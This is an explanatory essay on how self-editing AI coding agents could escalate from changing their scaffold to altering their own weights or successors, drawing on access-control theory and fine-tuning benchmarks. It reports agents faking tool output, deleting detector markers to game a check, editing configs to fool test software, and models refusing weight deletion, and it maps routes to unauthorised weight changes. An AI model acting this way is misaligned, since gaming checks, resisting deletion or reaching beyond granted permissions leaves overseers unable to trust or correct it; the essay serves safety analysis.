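# How an AI agent that edits its own scaffold can come to change its weights or its successor

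## Four levels at which an AI system can be changed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose what to do next. Some developers let these agents rewrite the software they run on. In the best-known research systems, agents are allowed to edit their prompts, tools and control code, but not the underlying model. These agents also run code, however, so an agent with permission to edit its own prompts might also be able to start a training job, alter the training data or overwrite the file that holds the model, depending on what its computer can access.

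### The parts of a coding agent

An agent that fixes bugs for a software company might receive a bug report from a developer, open the source files, change some lines, run the tests and submit a patch. Its decisions come from a language model, a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. What the network learned is stored in its weights, often billions of numbers, which determine how the model behaves. Training adjusts the weights, while ordinary use only reads them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and a single checkpoint can power many conversations at once for unrelated customers.

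By itself the model turns text into text and keeps nothing from one call to the next. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, supplies the rest. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$, which is the code that determines, for instance, when to call the model again and when to stop.

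Ren and colleagues keep the execution state outside the pair. This state includes the conversation so far, half-finished plans and cached computations, and it normally disappears when the task ends. Suppose the bug-fixing agent discovers that one repository needs an unusual test command and uses that command for the next hour. The agent has adapted, but the next session will start without the command. If the agent writes the command into its instruction file, it has changed $\Sigma$. Ren and colleagues count only durable changes like this one as self-improvement.

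### The levels, with one edit at each

The scaffold level covers changes to the agent's own scaffold that leave its weights unchanged. For example, the bug-fixing agent might rewrite its editing tool so that the tool replaces one line instead of the whole file.

The code level covers changes to other software that runs, tests, serves or trains AI models. Suppose the company also develops models, and the agent edits the script that scores new ones so that a test that times out counts as a pass. The edit doesn't change any weights, but the script's scores will affect which weights people get. Agents already do a lot of ordinary programming inside AI companies. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May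 2026.

A weight-level change alters the weights of the model that powers the agent or its future instances. For example, the agent might start a fine-tuning job (further training of an existing model on new data) on its own past bug fixes, and the resulting model would replace the checkpoint it runs on. The research system in *SIA* (2026) alternates scaffold edits with weight updates. In the system in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), the model writes the weight change itself, and the edited model makes the next edit.

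The successor level covers changes to how a later model is designed or trained. For example, the agent might alter the reward function for a model the company plans to release next year. The reward function is the code that scores a model's attempts during training.

These levels necessarily overlap. A reward function is software, so editing one is a code-level change, and it becomes a successor-level change as soon as a training run uses it. The levels classify edits by what they end up changing. The agent's command may look the same at every level, since each edit can be made by writing text to a file.

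| Level | What remains after the session | Who else it affects | How to inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | New prompts, tools, notes or control code | Later sessions that load the same scaffold | Compare the old and new text | Restore the old files |
| Code | The edited software and whatever it has produced since | Everyone who runs that software | Compare the text, then trace which jobs ran it | Restore the files, then find and redo the affected work |
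| Weight | A new checkpoint | Every user and agent it serves | Test the model's behaviour; reading the numbers reveals little | Reload the earlier checkpoint, if a copy survives |
| Successor | A training recipe, later a model that carries its effects | Users of the later model | Read the recipe, then test the finished model | Correct the recipe and train again |

Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight changes, which take more computing and alter the model's behaviour across all its tasks. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but reversing a scaffold change requires that someone kept the old version and noticed the change. Restoring an agent's prompt also doesn't undo the patches the agent shipped in the meantime.

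Other writers have ranked these kinds of change by risk. A table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates writing new skills as medium risk, an agent's edits to its own system prompt as high, and fine-tuning as very high. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a proposal without an implementation, has a similar ranking, with an additional top level for changes to the machinery that proposes and evaluates improvements. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they depend on which component an edit changes. Both rankings therefore place a prompt edit below fine-tuning, even if the new prompt tells the agent to fine-tune a model.

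### The Darwin Gödel Machine, a scaffold-level system

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. They let a coding agent edit its own code, then measured the new version's performance on a benchmark.

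Their system starts with an archive that holds one simple agent. It has a command line, an editing tool that can only overwrite whole files, and a model whose weights never change. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive with a probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the agent's benchmark score and $n$ the number of working children it already has. High scorers get picked more, but their advantage wears off. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children carries about the same weight (0.05) as an agent that solves 20% and has none. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement. The parent writes that improvement into its own codebase, which yields a child. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the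 archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent, because a weak agent sometimes turns out to be the ancestor of a strong one.

After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the SWE-bench work throughout. The changes included an editing tool that could replace a single string and a workflow that made several attempts and had a model choose among them.

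To test how much of this gain came from self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent, unchanged, did all the editing. That version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points did not depend on the editor improving. A version without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, reached only 23.0%. They also moved the finished scaffold to other models and concluded that the gains carry over. The gains did carry over on SWE-bench, where the starting agent solved 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The support from Polyglot is much weaker, because moving the scaffold from o3-mini to either Claude model left a gain of just over one point.

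The system also gamed its own checks. When its context grew long, the model sometimes wrote a fake tool call and fake output as plain text. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's paper on the system it built with the University of British Columbia, describes a log that showed unit tests passing when they had never run. The log stayed in the context, so in later steps the model proceeded as if the code worked.

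The researchers then had the system try to fix this fault. The scaffold inserted special markers whenever a real tool call took place, and a detector searched for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding fakes and using real tools. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 through real improvements, such as stripping out invented tool results. Another scored 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, so that the detector had nothing to find. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection functions from the agents during self-modification, and report that this kind of gaming happened more often when they did not. They caught it because the archive records every change. But the detector relied on markers produced by code the agent could edit, a design mistake that would be easy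 to repeat with much more at stake.

The agents could not change the search (the archive and the choice of parents) or retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues name both as future work and imagine an agent that rewrites its own training script to update the model. Hyperagents, a related system, allows more expressive scaffold edits but also leaves the weights unchanged.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a simpler design in which the best agent so far edits the codebase to make the next one. Agents are ranked on benchmark score (half the weight), cost (a quarter) and speed (a quarter). Over 15 rounds, at an API cost of about $7,000, the agent went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. These scores are noisy; the agent scored 27% in the round before it reached 53%. The editable code also included the agent's overseer, a second model that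 checks for loops and strange behaviour every 30 seconds by default and can cancel a run.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools extend what the hands can make, but don't make them more dexterous. In their formal version, if fixed weights limit the quality a system can attain, scaffold edits can approach that limit, but only a change to the weights or architecture can raise it. The limit is an assumption, as they acknowledge, and so is the claim that scaffold edits can widen what a frozen model can do. They propose an experiment to test the second assumption but have not run it. If they are right, any process that keeps rewarding higher scores will eventually reach a point where further gains require changing the weights or architecture.

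### Escalation, and which "self" changes

Escalation occurs when an agent with permission to change one level comes to change a deeper one. The sequence of steps that leads there is called a route. For example, the bug-fixing agent, which is allowed to edit its own tools, could write and use a tool that submits jobs to the company's training cluster. If the cluster accepts the job and the servers load the result, the agent has used its permission to edit the scaffold to change its weights. The definition does not require a motive. The agent could be following an instruction to raise its score, or it could have mistaken one directory for another. Deleting the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine was not escalation, because that edit changed only the scaffold.

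Calling all of these changes "self-modification" is ambiguous, because "self" can mean at least three things here: the running instance, the future instances served from the same checkpoint, or a later model. This ambiguity is well known in writing on AI identity. *The Pando Problem* distinguishes the partner in one conversation from all the conversations that run on the same weights, and a LessWrong forum post, *models differ in identity propensities*, lists six possible boundaries of the self, one of which includes the model with its memory and tools.

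A scaffold edit changes the running instance only if the program reloads the edited file. Otherwise it takes effect in later sessions of that agent. It doesn't affect other instances on the same checkpoint, such as a translation service that uses the same weights with a different scaffold. A code edit to the program that serves the model can alter every instance, while an edit to the training or testing software alters a later model.

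A weight change normally doesn't affect a running instance, which continues on the weights its server has already loaded. Future instances get the new weights only after promotion, the step that makes a new checkpoint the one served to users and agents. So an agent that fine-tunes "itself" may be changing weights that its running process will never use. At the successor level, the later model can come out different while the present checkpoint stays identical, so an auditor who compares the agent's weights before and after will find no change.

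A model's answers about shutdown can depend on which of these levels it treats as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five openly available models on statements about what "I" refers to, with no preferences or goals in the training text. Models that had learned "I am my weights" refused deletion of their weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. But they approved a shutdown in 74% of responses when an identical copy would continue elsewhere, compared with 18% when an unrelated model would take over. The models had no tools and gave multiple-choice answers about hypothetical situations, so the results measure stated preferences, not what an agent would do.

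### Two meanings of "frozen"

Descriptions of scaffold-level systems often cite frozen weights as a reassurance. Frozen weights are a safeguard only if nothing the agent can do would change them, but "frozen" can also mean just that nobody is changing them.

Notation can easily obscure this difference. Ren and colleagues define scaffold improvement as an update for which $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$. This is a fine way to classify updates, but it doesn't establish that an agent with permission to update $\Sigma$ is unable to update $\theta$. To establish that, one would have to show that $\theta$ stays the same after *every* sequence of actions open to the agent, including those that work through another program with wider permissions. A long record of unchanged weights is poor evidence for this, because an agent that could change them but never had occasion to would leave the same record.

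The Darwin Gödel Machine's setup happened to make it hard for its agents to change the models' weights. The agents worked in sandboxes with limited network access and could reach the models only through the providers' interfaces, so the weights stayed on other companies' computers. If the same scaffold ran on a machine that stored an open-weight model in a folder the agent could write to, a paper could still truthfully call the model frozen until the agent overwrote it.

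## How permission to edit files can become power over weights

The routes from the scaffold to the weights share three steps. The agent writes something, a process with more authority than the agent reads it and acts on it, and the agent or its successor then runs on the resulting model. The agent may write a tool, a settings file, a log of its conversations or a file of weights. The process may be a training job, or just the server that loads whichever checkpoint is newest.

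Suppose the bug-fixing agent has a tool that cleans up bug reports by removing timestamps and repeated lines. The tool is part of the scaffold, so the agent is allowed to rewrite it. The company's model team imports the tool into a nightly fine-tuning job to clean the training data. The agent, trying to save time, then changes the tool so that it discards any text longer than 2,000 words. That night the fine-tuning job loads the new version and trains the model on data with no long documents. The job saves a checkpoint, the server loads it in the morning, and the agent's next session runs on a model that may be worse at reading long bug reports.

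The engineers who run the agent let it edit its tools, the model team let the job write checkpoints, and the platform team set the server to load the newest checkpoint. Each decision was reasonable, but nobody decided to let the agent change the model. Access-control software checks each request separately, such as whether a program may write to a file, so it approves the job's request to save a checkpoint no matter who wrote the code the job just ran.

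*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a payments system. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. It can check who is calling, but it cannot detect that the call began with untrusted text in an email.

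### When the weights depend on the scaffold

Let $C$ stand for the scaffold and $W$ for the weights ($\Sigma$ and $\theta$ in the notation of Ren and colleagues). An analysis that treats scaffold edits separately assumes that, however $C$ changes,

$$W(t+1) = W(t)$$

Once $C$ contains code that can affect training, this has to become

$$W(t+1) = f(W(t), C(t))$$

where $f$ covers everything the company does between one version of the model and the next, including training, testing and promotion. In the example, the cleaning tool is the part of $C$ that matters to $f$. The model also writes the scaffold edits, so $C(t+1)$ depends on $W(t)$ in turn, and a change at either level can come back to the level where it started.

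Comparing the weights daily is a poor way to tell which of the two equations is true. If the company promotes a new checkpoint every 30 days, the weights stay the same on the other 29 under either equation. On promotion day everyone expects the weights to change, and a comparison won't show which part of the change came from the agent's edit.

Ren and colleagues report that earlier reviews often treat fine-tuning and scaffolding as isolated topics, and their own definition of a weight update keeps the scaffold fixed. But they define a skill as a stored, reusable update that an agent makes to itself, and they allow for skills that trigger a weight update when the agent invokes them. If the agent stores such a skill as a tool, it edits its scaffold when it adds the tool and changes its weights when it uses the tool.

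In *SIA*, the weights depend on the scaffold by design. One model reads the logs of another model's attempts at a task and chooses whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the weights. If it chooses training, it also picks the training algorithm. The attempts used for training run through the current scaffold, so a different scaffold would produce different training data and therefore different weights. On a test of matching Chinese criminal cases to charges, scaffold edits alone raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and weight updates then raised it to 70.1%. The last figure is less reliable, because *SIA* describes the training rewards as coming from scripts run on the test cases. None of this was escalation, since the researchers had given the system permission to change both the scaffold and the weights.

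*SIA* compares its system with EUREKA, an earlier system in which a language model wrote reward functions that researchers used to train other models. The trained models never changed the model that wrote the rewards, whereas in *SIA*'s system the influence runs in a loop.

### Escalation as a path through a graph

We can map a deployment as a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each program, file and person involved is a point, and an arrow runs from $u$ to $v$ if control of $u$ gives influence over $v$. Many of the arrows come from file permissions. An arrow runs from a program to any file it may write to, and from a file to any program that reads or runs it.

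In the example, the session logs record the agent's past work, and the fine-tuning job may also use them.

| | Cleaning tool | Session logs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | write | none |
| Fine-tuning job | read, run | read | write |
| Model server | none | none | read |

The agent has no permission on the weights, but arrows lead from the agent to the cleaning tool, from the tool to the fine-tuning job, and from the job to the weights. Two more arrows lead from the weights to the server and from the server back to the agent. In graph theory terms, the weights are *reachable* from the agent. Escalation to the weight level requires a path like this. A program can search for one by marking every point one arrow away from the agent, then every point one arrow away from those, and so on until it finds nothing new. It follows each arrow at most once, so searching even a large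 graph takes little time.

Drawing the arrows correctly is much harder. The arrow from the cleaning tool to the fine-tuning job exists because of one import line in the model team's repository, and the engineers who run the agent may never open that repository. If they leave the arrow out, the search will find no path through the tool. People belong in the graph too. For example, a manager who approves training runs after reading the agent's summary is a point with arrows in and out.

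The graph can also have too many arrows, because influence often fades along a path. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake in a comment changes a file that the job reads, but not the weights. So a path is a reason to investigate, and finding no path is reassuring only if the graph is complete. Network engineers know a related difficulty as the cascade problem, which *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) describes as data passing improperly across a network of individually accredited systems.

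### The confused deputy

Programmers ran into this pattern decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

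Hardy asks who was to blame and has trouble finding anyone. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and, by his account, became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. Similarly, the agent's edits to the cleaning tool couldn't affect the weights until the model team imported the tool.

Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records could not give it one for those records.

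*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the confused deputy to four conditions:

1. The user lacks a privilege.
2. The deputy has that privilege.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. The deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence.

If the agent is the user, the fine-tuning job is the deputy and writing to the weights is the privilege, the example clearly meets every condition except the third. The third is less clear because the agent edited a file that the job was going to load anyway, rather than sending a request. This difference probably shouldn't count against the comparison. *Authorization Architectures* notes that, with AI agents, the harmful request typically arrives as content inside a document or a tool's response rather than as an explicit call.

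A bigger problem is that the four conditions also cover many programs that work as intended. A program that lets people change their own passwords writes to a file they can't edit themselves, and it meets all four. A deputy is confused when its authority serves a purpose nobody intended. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the case in which an attacker manipulates an agent: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

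In most writing on AI security, the agent is the deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salary, which the agent looks up in a database the employee isn't allowed to open. In escalation, the agent is in the employee's position, and the deputy may be a plain script with no language model.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers a case in between, where an agent that lacks a permission asks for help from an agent that has it. In one variant, the first agent configures and launches the second. The paper considers this variant only for systems designed to let agents start other agents, but an agent that rewrites its own scaffold might be able to add that ability.

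Capabilities would solve only part of the problem for weights. If the fine-tuning job lets its callers name a log file, and the agent gives the name of the weights file, this is the same as Hardy's case, and capabilities would stop it. With the cleaning tool, however, the job writes to the correct file using the correct authority. The agent has influenced only *what* the job writes, and a rule about who may write where doesn't prevent that.

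Hardy's story shows that a set of permissions can be harmful even if there is a good reason for each one and the code does what its programmers intended. It is a single case, so a company can't learn from it how common such combinations are in its own systems or how to find them.

### Whether a right can leak

An agent's permissions change while it works, because it creates files, starts programs and receives new access as its job expands. The search for a path assumed that the graph stays the same. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone could work out in advance what access such changes might lead to.

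They represent a computer system as a matrix like the table above. Each row is a subject, something that can act, such as a running program. Each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present, and if they are, it can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. In one of their examples, a process that creates a file becomes its owner, and an owner may give any other process the right to read the file.

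A command *leaks* a right if it puts the right into a cell that did not contain it before. A starting matrix is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak. Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every set of commands and every starting matrix, whether the matrix is safe.

The proof by Harrison and colleagues uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each subject stands for one square of the tape. A right that the subject holds over itself records the symbol on that square, and a right called *own* links each square to the next. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. The commands copy the machine's moves, and when the machine runs past the end of the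 tape used so far, a command creates a new subject. The matrix leaks a particular right exactly when the machine enters its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every matrix.

This result rules out a checker that works for every system, but a company may still be able to prove that its own deployment is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people can write a particular grammar and prove that it isn't. An agent that has a fixed set of files and can't start new programs or receive new rights is a far simpler case than the theorem covers.

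If the commands can't create anything, the question becomes decidable. But Harrison and colleagues show that it is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They also point out that the limits of real machines make safety decidable in principle, but not easy to decide.

They also have an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, although they consider such systems too restricted to be interesting. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in the proof about how hard this restricted case is and one concerning the translation between versions of the safety question.

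The 1976 definition can miss a risk from an agent if the analyst leaves out the wrong subjects. An owner can always give rights away, so nearly every system would count as unsafe if owners were included. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting "reliable" subjects from the matrix before the test. An analyst might well delete the fine-tuning job as reliable because it is the company's own software, which would remove every route that runs through it. But the job is reliable only in the sense that it won't give rights away, and it will still run whatever is in the cleaning tool.

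Another, more basic mismatch is that the weights in the example change even though the agent never gains the right to write to them. The cell for the agent and the weights stays empty throughout, so by this definition nothing has leaked.

### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warn that simple protection rules "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways", which vague arguments about security tend to miss. The take-grant model avoids the undecidability result by fixing the rules in advance. As Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, presents it, a system is a graph whose arrows carry rights, and a subject $x$ can do four things:

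- *Take*: if $x$ has the take right over $y$, it can acquire any right that $y$ holds.
- *Grant*: if $x$ has the grant right over $y$, it can give $y$ any right that $x$ holds.
- *Create*: $x$ can make a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- *Remove*: $x$ can give up its own rights.

The central question is whether $p$ can ever obtain a given right over $q$. In a graph that contains only subjects, $p$ can if it already has the right, or if a chain of take and grant arrows connects it to some subject that has it. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, provided that everyone cooperates. Suppose $x$ can take from $y$, and $y$ wants a right that $x$ holds. Then $y$ can create a new object $v$ with take and grant rights over it. Next, $x$ takes from $y$ the grant right over $v$ and uses it to put the wanted right into $v$, and $y$ takes the right out. An administrator who lets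 $x$ take rights from $y$ therefore also lets $y$ get rights from $x$ if the two cooperate.

*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a linear-time algorithm that answers the question for graphs containing only subjects. Linear time means time proportional to the number of points and arrows. Graphs that also contain passive objects need extra conditions, but an algorithm can still answer the question in linear time. This is true even though subjects can create any number of new objects, so creation alone doesn't explain why the general problem is undecidable.

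Full cooperation is a generous assumption, and Snyder also studies theft, in which $p$ acquires a right that no original owner grants. An owner can still contribute in other ways, for instance if someone has "duped" it. Snyder then works out the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to move. A similar count would be useful for an agent deployment, since a route that needs only the agent and one scheduled job is presumably easier to complete than one that needs five programs and a manager.

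None of these tests would flag the cleaning tool. Nobody in the example holds a take or grant right, so the agent can't obtain write access to the weights, and the algorithm would correctly answer no. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (1988), supplies what is missing. He adds rules for the movement of information, which can reach places where no right goes. Two of them are enough here:

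1. The agent can write to the cleaning tool and the fine-tuning job can read it, so information can pass from the agent to the job.
2. Information can pass from the agent to the job and the job can write to the weights, so information can pass from the agent to the weights.

Under these rules, the answer to the question about information is yes, although the answer to the question about rights is still no. Both questions take linear time to answer. A company that wants to know whether an agent can change its own weights therefore has to ask about information as well as rights, and most permission tables cover only rights.

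Bishop says that such a path shows a *possible* transfer, which may never have taken place. His rules also don't measure how much passes along the path, so they give the same result for a corrected spelling mistake and a rewritten data filter. The four take-grant rules can't represent a condition such as "only after a review", because a subject with the grant right may pass on any right it holds. Bishop's doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, concludes that people can use the model to look for security flaws in existing computer systems, but only if they extend it. For an agent deployment, running the algorithm is a small part of the work. Someone first has to represent the company's repositories, scheduled jobs and approval habits as a graph, and the result depends on how accurate that graph is.

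### A worked example with invented numbers

The risk from a path depends on how likely each step is. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. They cover three months at the bug-fixing company, where the agent has no write access to the weights.

In Route A, the fine-tuning job runs code that the agent has edited (probability 0.5), and the company promotes the result without reviewing it (0.2, the figure that an approval step would lower). The route has a probability of

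$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$$

In Route B, the company keeps the agent's sessions as training data (0.8), and training on them shifts the behaviour of the model that the company then serves (0.05). This gives

$$0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$$

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is one minus the chance that neither does:

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)(1 - 0.04) = 1 - 0.90 \times 0.96 = 0.136$$

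A risk assessment based on the table of direct permissions would put this chance at zero. Over four such quarters, again assuming independence, the chance would be $1 - 0.864^4$, or about 44%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because both routes use the same fine-tuning job and the same promotion step. Suppose both happen only when the company is rushing to release a product, which is one quarter in five. In a rushed quarter Route A has a probability of 0.5 and Route B 0.2, so their overall probabilities are still 0.10 and 0.04. The chance of at least one is now

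$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.8) = 0.12$$

which is slightly lower than before. But the chance of *both* is $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, five times the 0.004 that independence would give. The failures bunch together in the quarters when the staff have least time to deal with them.

A common cause can also be technical. *SIA* lists among its limitations that its scaffold edits and weight updates are both optimized for a high score from the same automatic checker. A flaw in that checker could therefore let through bad changes of both kinds, and agreement between the two wouldn't be evidence that either was good.

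In this example, the chance of at least one route occurring lies between 0.10 and 0.14, however the routes depend on each other. Dependence between a route's steps can cause a larger error. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 is correct only if 0.2 is the chance of an unreviewed promotion given that the job has run the agent's code. Two teams working from their own records would probably each report how often their own step happens overall.

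Suppose the company skips the review in every rushed quarter and never at other times, and the job runs the agent's code in 90% of rushed quarters and 40% of the others. The teams will still record 0.2 and 0.5, whose product is 0.10, but the true probability of Route A is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$.

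## Starting a fine-tuning job and deploying the result

The most direct way for an agent to get from editing its scaffold to changing its weights is to run a fine-tuning job itself. An agent that can write and run code already has many of the skills it needs, since a training script can be short and there are plenty of examples online. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agent also has to plan its attempts, build suitable data, keep jobs from crashing, test the results and keep track of everything over many hours.

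### The route in five steps

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this work in *PostTrainBench*. They gave each agent a small language model, a test on which to raise the model's score, and ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) for AI. In one log, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to write Python functions.

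An agent first needs a base model, and permission to download one or to read a checkpoint already on disk. It can easily pick a model too big for the GPU, or the wrong version of the right model. Many developers publish a raw version and an instruction-tuned version under nearly the same name. In another run, a Claude agent considered the instruction-tuned version before rereading its instructions, which required the raw one. In the Gemma run, Rank and colleagues had already chosen the model, so the agent only confirmed that it had a GPU and tested the model before fine-tuning, when it solved none of 20 problems.

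To build a dataset, the agent needs internet access, company records or a model that can write examples. Opus 4.5 searched the web for a public collection of coding exercises and wrote a filter to discard any that contained one of more than 70 function names from the test, because a model's score means little if it has seen the test questions. When training a model for a health test, Opus 4.5 sometimes made up the patients' questions and wrote the answers itself, so a lack of outside data isn't much of an obstacle.

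The training job needs either a local GPU or an account with a company that rents them. The agent's first job had 203,178 examples and was 38% done after almost six hours, when a time limit on the command stopped it. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and processed more of them at once, and this job finished. Rank and colleagues put the price of a rented H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. The run lasted 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Claude, so the total with GPU rental was roughly $30. On a hosted platform such as Modal, which *SIA* used, an agent needs a credential and an account to bill, so permission to spend money might matter more than permission to write to any particular file.

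Evaluation needs the test and a machine that can run the new checkpoint. The agent's checkpoint wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing from its folder. After the agent fetched the file from the original model, the checkpoint solved 28.7% of 150 problems, and another round of training raised this to 37.3%.

The agent then ended the task by copying the checkpoint into a folder called "final_model". No user or agent ever ran on the result, so the benchmark covers the first four steps but not promotion. At a company, promotion would require write access to the place the server loads checkpoints from, or to the setting that names the current model. Promotion can also bring new problems, since a model trained for one task may have become worse at others, and the server may lay out conversations differently from the training data. Gemini 3 Pro had a similar layout problem in the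 benchmark, where it had trained a model on one layout and the test software used another. It changed a label in the model's configuration so that the software would misidentify the model's type and switch layouts, and it mentioned this in its final message.

### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Leaving out a scaling factor, the model then computes with

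$$W' = W + BA$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$. The rank $r$ is small. A $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, as in *SIA*, the adapter holds $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 = 262{,}144$ numbers, or 1.6% as many.

An adapter mainly saves memory. For each weight it trains, the software also stores the direction in which to change it and some running averages, and a common setup needs around 16 bytes per weight in total. Training all of a model with 4 billion weights therefore takes 64 GB, which just fits on an 80 GB H100 if the rest of the job uses little memory. A model with 120 billion weights would take 1,920 GB, the combined memory of 24 of these GPUs. With an adapter, the extra storage applies only to the 1% or 2% of weights being trained, and the agent can also compress the fixed weights. Each step still has to run the data through the whole model,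 so the job doesn't speed up in proportion to the reduction in trained weights.

Agents already use adapters often. Rank and colleagues found them in nearly all of GPT-5.3 Codex's tasks. Kimi K2.5 also compressed the fixed weights to 4 bits each in over half of its scripts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro instead trained all the weights in about two thirds of cases.

An adapter can stay in its own small file, which the server loads alongside the original checkpoint. The change is then easy to undo by removing the file. However, an auditor who compares the checkpoint before and after fine-tuning will find it unchanged, even though the model now behaves differently. A check that the weights are frozen therefore has to cover the adapters the server loads as well as the checkpoint.

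### Which model the agent can retrain

Suppose the bug-fixing company runs its agent on an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and keeps the weights file on its own server. If the agent can read that file, it can train an adapter on its own past fixes. If it can also get the server to load the adapter, its next session will run on weights that it trained.

If the agent calls a closed model instead, the weights are on the provider's computers and the agent can't read them. It can still train another model and route work to it. For example, it might train a small model to sort incoming bug reports, then edit its own control code to use that model for the sorting. The closed model would be unchanged and would still make the harder decisions, but each time the agent sends another kind of work to the small model, more of the agent's behaviour comes from weights it trained.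 Some providers have also offered fine-tuning of closed models as a service. The provider then changes the weights, and the customer's agent only has to request the change and switch to the new version.

The agents in *PostTrainBench* ran on models like Claude and GPT, but they trained other models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, that would make poor replacements for the agents' own. The results are evidence that agents can fine-tune models. They are weaker evidence that an agent could improve itself this way, since it would need a lot more hardware and would be starting from a model that experts had already trained extensively.

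### How well agents did

The benchmark paired four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with seven tests, making 28 jobs. Two of the tests covered mathematics, and the others covered science, coding, function calling (writing a correct request to a piece of software), creative writing and health advice. Rank and colleagues gave the agents no training data, starter code or settings, told them never to ask for help, and let them use the internet freely.

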